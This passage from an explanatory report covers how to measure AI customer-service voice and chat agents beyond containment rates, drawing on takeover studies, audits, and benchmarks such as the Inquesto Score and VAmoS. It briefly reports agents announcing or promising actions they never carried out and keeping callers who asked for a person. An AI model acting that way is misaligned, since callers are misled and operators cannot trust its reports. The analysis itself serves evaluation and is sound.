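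| Software flagged frustration or doubt, and a worker took over | 954 | +41% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| A worker took over without an alert | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The researchers took the percentage changes in duration directly from a model of its logarithm, a method that is accurate only for small changes. The exact figures are 21% and 50% longer for the first two rows and 48% shorter for the last.

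About two-thirds of the takeovers were technical, and in these the workers maintained service quality but took longer. The average rating was almost identical to that of the matched chats, though the margin of error allows a difference of nearly 0.2 points either way. Frustrated customers did much worse. Their chats took longest, and more of them had to come back with the same problem.

### Why frustrated customers stayed dissatisfied

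Wang and colleagues blame the bad results on the late alerts for frustration and on what followed, when the workers who took over put in less effort. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, a state in which people stop trying because they believe that nothing they do will help. They counted the workers' messages after the takeover and had a language model rate their content:

| After the takeover | Frustration alert | Technical alert | No alert |
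|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's messages | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Average delay before a reply | 21.0 s | 20.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 44% | 58% | 57% |
| Quality of the solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

The biggest gap, in the workers' share of exchanges, is weak evidence about effort. The averages imply that the AI system had already handled about seven exchanges before a frustration alert, compared with about three before a technical one, so the workers' share would be lower even with equal effort. The other gaps are smaller. After frustration alerts, workers sent about one message fewer and took the initiative less often, which suggests that they tried a little less hard. But nobody asked them why, and they may also have written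 less because the customer had left or because the AI system had already tried the obvious solutions.

Pay is another possible reason. Workers received a fixed amount for each routine chat, and the researchers mention a quality bonus only for the other chats. This gave workers little incentive to spend extra time on an angry customer. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same for technical takeovers.

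A more basic problem with the comparison is that Alibaba assigned workers to the AI system at random, but not the kinds of takeover. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the subject, the customer's history, and the mood and urgency of the first message. But a chat counted as a frustration case only if the customer became frustrated later, while its matched chat could have gone well. Some of those frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human worker too, so the drop of 0.93 points reflects the difficulty of the case and the AI system's mistakes as well as how well the worker handled the takeover.

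Ratings fell almost as much, by 0.86 points, in chats that no worker took over, although these chats presumably gave the least cause for concern. This makes it even harder to blame the takeover for the low ratings. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, and the researchers suggest that they disliked how the AI system communicated. If so, a worker who takes over starts with a customer already inclined to give a low rating. Technical takeovers did not show this drop in ratings, perhaps because they happened early.

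Customers rated only 17% of all chats. They rated 23% (446 of 1,908) in the frustration comparison and 15% to 17% in the other comparisons. If angry customers are more willing to leave a rating, the average rating makes the service look worse than it was.

Some evidence suggests that stepping in early helps. Workers who took over without an alert did so earlier than those who responded to a frustration alert, and their chats' ratings fell by 0.52 points rather than 0.93. With so few ratings, that difference could be due to chance. The difference in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is more convincing. But the workers chose which chats to join and may have picked ones they could still save. The data also don't show whether they joined because of a technical problem or the customer's mood.

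A company could test the timing by sending a random half of its frustration alerts earlier than the rest and comparing how many problems were solved in each group. It could also offer extra training, incentives and recognition to workers who take over these chats, as Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. She warns that workers who did nothing else would face angry customers all the time.

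### Do these results apply to phone calls?

The result for technical takeovers seems the most likely to carry over to phone calls, because the person can do something that the agent can't. Many of Infinitus's takeovers are probably of this kind, since a trainer can ask the question that the agent skipped. The time a takeover adds may be quite different on the phone. Taobao's workers handled about three chats at once and took around 20 seconds to reply after a takeover. On the phone, a person can talk to only one caller, and 20 seconds of silence might end the call. The trainer has to read the record before she speaks, or the agent has to tell the caller how long the wait will be.

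A trainer listening to a call may notice frustration sooner than one reading a chat. But a caller can hang up in a second, and the change of voice makes a takeover more noticeable. The system Alibaba tested dates from 2024, and newer agents may annoy customers less.

A 2023 field experiment in a call centre, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that voice-based AI reduced complaints in some cases, but that speech recognition failures led more customers to ask for a person and worsened the results. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to people who were late repaying a loan. AI callers were much less successful than human callers at getting them to pay. Having people take over six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but not all. A year later, borrowers the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment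 and were more likely to miss later payments.

In that study, people took over between calls, not during them. Borrowers avoiding a debt also have little in common with insurance employees answering questions about a drug. The lasting difference is still a reason to follow up with customers for months after a takeover, because the damage may not show in the call the person took over.

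## Turning breakdowns into a measure of reliability

A company can easily calculate two figures from the transfer log of its automated calls. The takeover rate is the share of calls that a person took over, and containment is the share that finished without being passed to a person. Managers often set targets for containment because contained calls save staff time, but neither figure measures whether callers got the right result.

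The US Postal Service aimed to contain 80% of the calls to its customer line, an older, menu-based system. By its own count, it contained 62% in fiscal year 2018 and 78% in the first eight months of fiscal year 2021. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) found that the 78% was overstated because it included callers who had hung up without an answer. In most contained calls, the caller hung up before the recorded thank-you message. Some of these callers had heard what they needed and others had lost patience, but the Postal Service didn't distinguish between them. The auditors recommended reporting completed and abandoned calls separately.

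Containment also varied with the subject of the call, from 93% for general inquiries to under 5% for some matters that needed a specialist. The system classified every call as a general inquiry until the caller chose something else, so people who gave up at the first menu presumably counted as contained general inquiries. The auditors thought the transfers to specialists were good because those callers reached someone more likely to solve the problem.

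Surveys of callers may leave out the calls that automation handled alone. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month to the US pension and benefits agency in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. In the post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had solved their problem at the first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation don't get that survey. Although the auditors confirmed that the agency's published telephone figures were accurate, the survey result doesn't show how well automation served those callers.

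### A thousand calls, record by record

Suppose that the invented bank's voice agent takes 1,000 calls in a week and staff take over 120 of them, which makes containment 88%. Somebody then checks every record of every call:

| What happened | Calls | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task or rightly refused it | 610 | Every test of the procedure passes |
| The caller hung up without a result | 110 | The last completed step and who ended the call |
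| The agent kept a caller who had asked for a person | 20 | The transcript, next to the transfer log |
| The agent skipped a required step | 70 | The tool calls, next to the procedure |
| The agent announced something it hadn't done | 40 | The transcript, next to the tool results |
| The agent stored a misheard detail | 30 | The recording, next to the stored value |
| A person took over | 120 | The transfer log |

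The agent completed 61% of the calls correctly. Refusals belong in the first row because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, some calls should end in a refusal.

A company that uses only the transfer log will report 88%. If it also removes the callers who hung up without a result, it gets 77%. Searching the transcripts for ignored requests for a person lowers this to 75%, and checking the transcripts and tool calls against the procedure lowers it to 64%. The last 30 failures appear only in the recordings.

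Most callers in those last three groups of failures would have had no reason to complain. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, found that tone doesn't show whether a customer is quietly satisfied or quietly giving up, and that satisfied customers put up with many fixable problems without mentioning them.

This agent is careless, since it kept 270 calls that it didn't complete correctly. Suppose the bank makes it more cautious, so that it passes 400 calls to staff. It could have completed 70 of them, but now it fails in only 30 of the calls it keeps. A third version passes every call to staff. The staff times in the table are based on the earlier figures of 6 minutes for a takeover and 60 for a failed call, and on the assumption that staff complete every call they receive.

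| | Careless | Cautious | Passes on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 88% | 60% | 0% |
| Calls passed on that the agent could have completed | 30 | 70 | 640 |
| Calls kept and not completed correctly | 270 | 30 | 0 |
| Staff time | 282 hours | 70 hours | 100 hours |

The careless version has the highest containment but takes four times as many hours as the cautious one. The third version, which has the lowest containment, isn't the best choice either, because it takes staff away from other work for 640 calls that didn't need them. If a takeover lasted 30 minutes, that version would take the most time, at 500 hours.

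A change in containment may therefore reflect only a change in how readily the agent gives up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models that made the same predictions differed greatly in how readily they gave up, so replacing the model can raise containment even if the new one is no better at the task.

### The Inquesto Score

A more useful measure counts the calls that went right. Baali and Raj published one in September 2026, the Inquesto Score. It is the percentage of test calls in which the agent achieved the caller's goal without a serious failure. Every kind of failure has a fixed severity:

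| Level | Meaning | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Cosmetic issue | The agent's turns average more than 60 words |
| S2 | Degraded experience | The median reply takes more than 1.5 seconds, or the agent starts speaking at least half a second before the caller has finished |
| S3 | Functional failure | A reply takes more than 3 seconds or never comes; the agent talks over the caller in at least a third of its turns, and at least twice; it goes back to a detail that the caller has corrected; it refuses to serve the verified account holder |
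| S4 | Material risk | The agent gives wrong information about the account or the policy, or promises an action and never carries it out |
| S5 | Critical failure | The agent changes an account before verifying the caller, or an impostor obtains a change or account details |

A functional failure or anything worse fails the call. In the formula, g(c) is 1 if call c achieved its goal and 0 if it didn't:

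pass(c) = 1 if g(c) = 1 and the worst failure in c is below S3; otherwise 0

Inquesto Score = 100 × (sum of pass(c) over all calls) / (number of calls)

The best agent passed 137 of its 306 calls, so its score is 100 × 137 / 306 = 44.8. Baali and Raj report this score with the number of calls and a 95% confidence interval of 39.3 to 50.4, the range of true scores that fit the sample reasonably well.

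To judge whether a call achieved its goal, software first checks the tool calls for the required action, so a refund that the agent only promised doesn't count. A language model then confirms the outcome from the conversation. In a call from an impostor, the goal is for the agent to change nothing and reveal nothing.

The 306 calls all concern billing. In 24 scenarios the caller wants something done. Each runs under three sound conditions (clean audio, a telephone line and background chatter) and with four synthetic voices, which makes 288 calls. Six more scenarios test identity verification, three with the account holder and three with an impostor. Each runs once under each sound condition, which adds 18 calls.

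Baali and Raj tested 13 configurations of one agent, varying only the language model, where it ran, and how long a silence the agent treated as the end of a turn. The scores ranged from 6 to 45. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lengthening the silence from 400 to 700 and then 1,100 milliseconds raised the score from 24 to 39 and then 45, because the agent interrupted less and answered fewer half-finished requests. One Llama model scored 36 on the researchers' own machines and 20 through a hosted service. A company therefore has to measure again after changing a setting or supplier, even if the model stays the same.

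Of the failed calls, 33% failed only on audio evidence, and counting them lowered the average score by 24 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the most, scoring 19 instead of 65. Its calls went through an institutional gateway that affected the response time, so its low score reflects that set-up rather than the model.

#### Moving the threshold

Baali and Raj also calculated the score with stricter and laxer rules:

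| Agent | S2 or worse fails | S3 or worse fails (standard) | S4 or worse fails | Only S5 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1,100 ms | 44 | 45 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 700 ms | 3 | 26 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 ms | 0 | 19 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 700 ms | 0 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Average change, all 13 agents | −12.8 | | +24.5 | +25.0 |

The paper's own figures show that the order of the agents changes with the threshold, although the paper describes it as stable. When the threshold moves from S3 to S4, Claude Haiku 4.5 goes from sixth place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from joint tenth to second. Slow replies count as S3, so an accurate but slow agent can rank poorly at the S3 threshold and very well at S4. A company has to decide how much its callers mind waiting before it uses the score to choose an agent.

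The score also treats every failure from S3 upwards alike, so a pause of 3.1 seconds counts as much as giving an impostor access to an account. Impostors obtained a change or account details 40 times in 117 calls across the 13 agents. That is a very poor result, but such calls make up only 3% of the test and hardly affect the score. Baali and Raj therefore list the failures by severity alongside the score.

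Some verdicts depend on which language model judges the conversations. When a second model judged the same transcripts, its decisions matched the first model's 91% of the time for wrong information but only 68% of the time for corrected details. Leaving the judge out raised the scores by 12 points but barely changed the ranking. The score is therefore safer for comparing agents under the same rules than as an absolute figure. Baali and Raj don't claim that it is the chance of success on a real call.

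### Satisfied callers and failed calls

The second VAmoS study, *VAmoS Part Deux*, also from September 2026, is a harder test than the first. The agent answers an energy company's billing line. Each simulated caller has two to four requests, such as recording a payment and switching to paperless bills. The caller is angry in half the calls, and some calls have street noise, café chatter or a television in the background.

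Veris AI ran 14 voice agents through 100 such tasks three times each. It removed 402 of the 4,200 calls because the test itself had gone wrong, leaving 3,798. To pass, an agent had to keep the account closed until it had verified the caller, make exactly the right changes in the right order, and meet the other requirements of the task, such as stating the right amount.

The agents completed 29.1% of the calls. Grok Voice did best with 44.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live with 40.1% and GPT-Live with 39.2%, though the differences between these three could be due to chance. The weakest agent completed 17.3%. The researchers deliberately picked difficult combinations of requests, so these rates are much lower than a company should expect on simple calls. In their preliminary tests, a reference agent handled 94 of 112 single requests correctly.

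In 99.0% of the calls, the agents neither used nor revealed account information too early, but they made exactly the right changes to the account in only 54.8%. They completed 56.3% of the calls with two requests and 23.8% of those with four. A television in the background cut the completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%, because some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it.

The simulated callers reported meeting their goal in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed. A company relying on these reports would have estimated its success rate at about 55%, nearly twice the true figure.

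The results for calm and angry callers also show how little containment has to do with completion:

| | Calm callers | Angry callers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls completed correctly | 27.8% | 30.4% |
| Calls transferred to a person | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Containment | 95.9% | 92.4% |

The containment rate is more than three times the completion rate in both groups. It is also higher for the calm calls, although the agents completed slightly more of the angry ones. The two groups had different tasks, so the anger itself may not have affected completion.

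One successful test call is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. A typical agent passed at least one attempt and failed at least one on 45 of the 100 tasks, partly because the background noise differed between attempts.

### Offers of a person and actual handoffs

Even the number of escalations depends on what the company counts. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Airbnb's text-based support assistant. In the old version, one model decided what to do and also wrote the reply, so it could tell a user that a person would help without having decided to transfer them. In the new version, a large model makes the decisions and has to call a specific tool to escalate. A smaller model writes the reply and can't start an escalation.

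Airbnb randomly gave 1,328 users the old version and 1,346 the new one:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that sent the user to a person on request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies that offered to connect the user to a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual handoffs | 8.56% | 8.20% |

A company that counted only the offers would report that escalation had fallen by three quarters, although about as many users as before reached a person.

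Zhao and colleagues take the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new version wasn't keeping people from the staff they needed. This evidence is fairly weak because the groups were small. If the rates are shares of users, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2.5 percentage points to a rise of about 1.7. The rate could also stay steady while the mix of users who get through changes, for example if more users with simple questions reach a person and fewer with urgent problems do. A company can detect this only if it records the reason for every handoff, as the new version does.

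The share of users who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 points in this test, but the increase could have been due to chance. In a later comparison with about 139,000 sessions for each version, the rise was about 1.8 points and clearly not due to chance. Small tests can easily overestimate an effect by this much.

### What to publish together

No single figure can replace containment, but a handful of figures published together can. Suppose that the invented bank has a month of 10,000 calls with the same proportions as before. Staff took over 1,200 calls, and nobody joined the other 8,800. The bank draws 300 of those 8,800 at random and has reviewers check each one against the recording, the log and the procedure. At ten minutes a call, this takes 50 hours. The bank can then publish a table like this:

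| Figure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 88% | Transfer log |
| Correct completion by the agent | 61% (56% to 65%) | Random sample |
| Takeovers by reason | 300 because the caller asked, 200 because the procedure required it, 700 after a flag | Transfer log |
| False alarms | 300 of 700 flags | Review of the flagged calls |
| Missed breakdowns | About 2,200 (1,800 to 2,700) | Random sample |
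| Critical errors in calls nobody joined | 10% (7% to 14%) | Random sample |
| Unauthorised actions or disclosures in those calls | None found (up to 1%) | Random sample |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. To halve the width of a range, the bank would need to sample about four times as many calls.

#### Completion and takeovers

The reviewers found that the agent had correctly completed 208 of the 300 sampled calls, or 69.3%. At that rate, it would have completed about 6,100 of the 8,800 calls, which is 61% of all 10,000. The bank should divide by all the calls it received, because leaving out people who hung up early would raise the percentage without helping any caller.

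The bank also has to decide what to do with a call that was only partly successful. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) sorts conversations into seven end states. It separates full from partial resolution and has two more states for invalid and unfinished conversations that the agent handled well. The other three are failures, in which the model lacked an ability, the company hadn't given it the necessary knowledge, or both. The bank can use these failure states to see who has to fix the problem.

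Each takeover needs a recorded reason because only some takeovers result from a mistake. Of the 1,200 takeovers in the table, only the 700 that followed a flag are of much use for evaluating the agent and the detector.

#### False alarms and missed breakdowns

The reviewers judged that 300 of the 700 flagged calls hadn't broken down when the trainer joined, so 43% of the flags were false alarms. That figure is partly guesswork, because the trainer's arrival changed the rest of the call. The bank could learn more by letting the agent continue in a small random share of flagged calls and counting how many it completes. It should do this only where a failure would be easy to repair, and never when the caller has asked for a person.

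The other 400 flags were correct. In 75 of the 300 sampled calls, or 25%, the reviewers found a turn where a person should have joined. In another 17, the caller left without a result for a reason that had nothing to do with the agent. The estimate of missed breakdowns is therefore 25% of 8,800, or 2,200, and the detector's recall is

400 / (400 + 2,200) ≈ 15%

Based on the confidence interval for missed breakdowns, the detector's recall is between 13% and 18%. A detector with recall this low may still have done well on a test set of calls that had all broken down, like the one at Infinitus.

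#### Critical errors and the rule of three

Each kind of critical error needs its own count, because the bank can correct a skipped question more easily than a disclosure to a thief. The reviewers found no disclosures to thieves in 300 calls, but there may have been some in the other 8,500. If 1% of calls had such an error, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, or up to 88 of the 8,800 calls.

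If a sample of n calls contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Calls checked, no error found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This calculation holds only if the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only four in five, the limit for 300 calls rises to about 1.2%. The agent must also stay the same throughout, so the bank can't combine calls from before and after an update.

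A random sample of all calls may include too few of the risky ones. If 500 of the 8,800 calls concern a new card, a sample of 300 will contain only about 17 of them. The bank should draw a second sample from those 500 and report its result separately.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports critical errors in this way for a customer support agent. Experts found critical errors in five of 722 conversation segments, or 0.7%, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. In a separate assessment, 9.3% of the agent's interactions contained at least one mistake of any severity in advice, questions or actions. After the launch, the agent's weekly average automation rate was between 84% and 88%, but neither error rate can be calculated from that. The company's limit for critical errors was 5%, which is far too high for an agent that can give strangers access to bank accounts.

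### The limits of simulated callers

Before an agent goes live, a company can test it on simulated callers, as in the Inquesto and VAmoS tests. How much the results mean depends on how closely the simulated callers behave like real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 typed service tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people. They gave all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried another approach, whereas people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against other people. More capable models were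 not reliably more realistic.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on typed retail tasks. The simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones, so a company can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed number of points. The agent's success rate also changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a good average could hide poor service to them.

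Simulated callers on the phone also depart from their instructions. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, they did so in 305 of the excluded calls, for example by skipping a request, supplying a figure they were supposed to ask for, or hanging up while the agent was looking something up. Bogavelli and colleagues have a language model check whether each simulated caller stuck to its goal, and they rerun the call if it didn't. Excluding or rerunning these calls makes the comparison between agents fairer, but real callers also forget requests and hang up.

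Excluding calls can greatly change an agent's measured completion rate. One of the 14 agents, built on the platform Vapi, used filler phrases while a tool was running, and the simulated caller often hung up in response, despite instructions to wait. The researchers removed 85 of this agent's 300 calls because of such faults in the caller. Together with the agent's other exclusions, this raised its completion rate from 14.7% to 20.5%. The correction is right if human callers would have stayed on the line, but the study had no human callers to test this.

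Simulation is more dependable for choosing between versions of an agent. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested this on a chat agent that handles questions about cards at the digital bank Nubank. Across four versions that had already served customers, the failure rates in simulated and real conversations were closely correlated, though four is a very small sample. The bank then tested alternative language models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and used the model that did best with some of its customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation to find differences big enough to affect a decision and don't expect it to reproduce the bank's real figures.

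Simulated calls also let a company test situations that a monthly sample of 300 may not contain, such as an impostor who knows the customer's address. The pass rate then depends on the choice of scenarios, so it belongs in a separate table from the figures for real calls. When the same version of an agent has handled both simulated and real calls, the company can compare the two tables to see how far it can trust its simulated callers.
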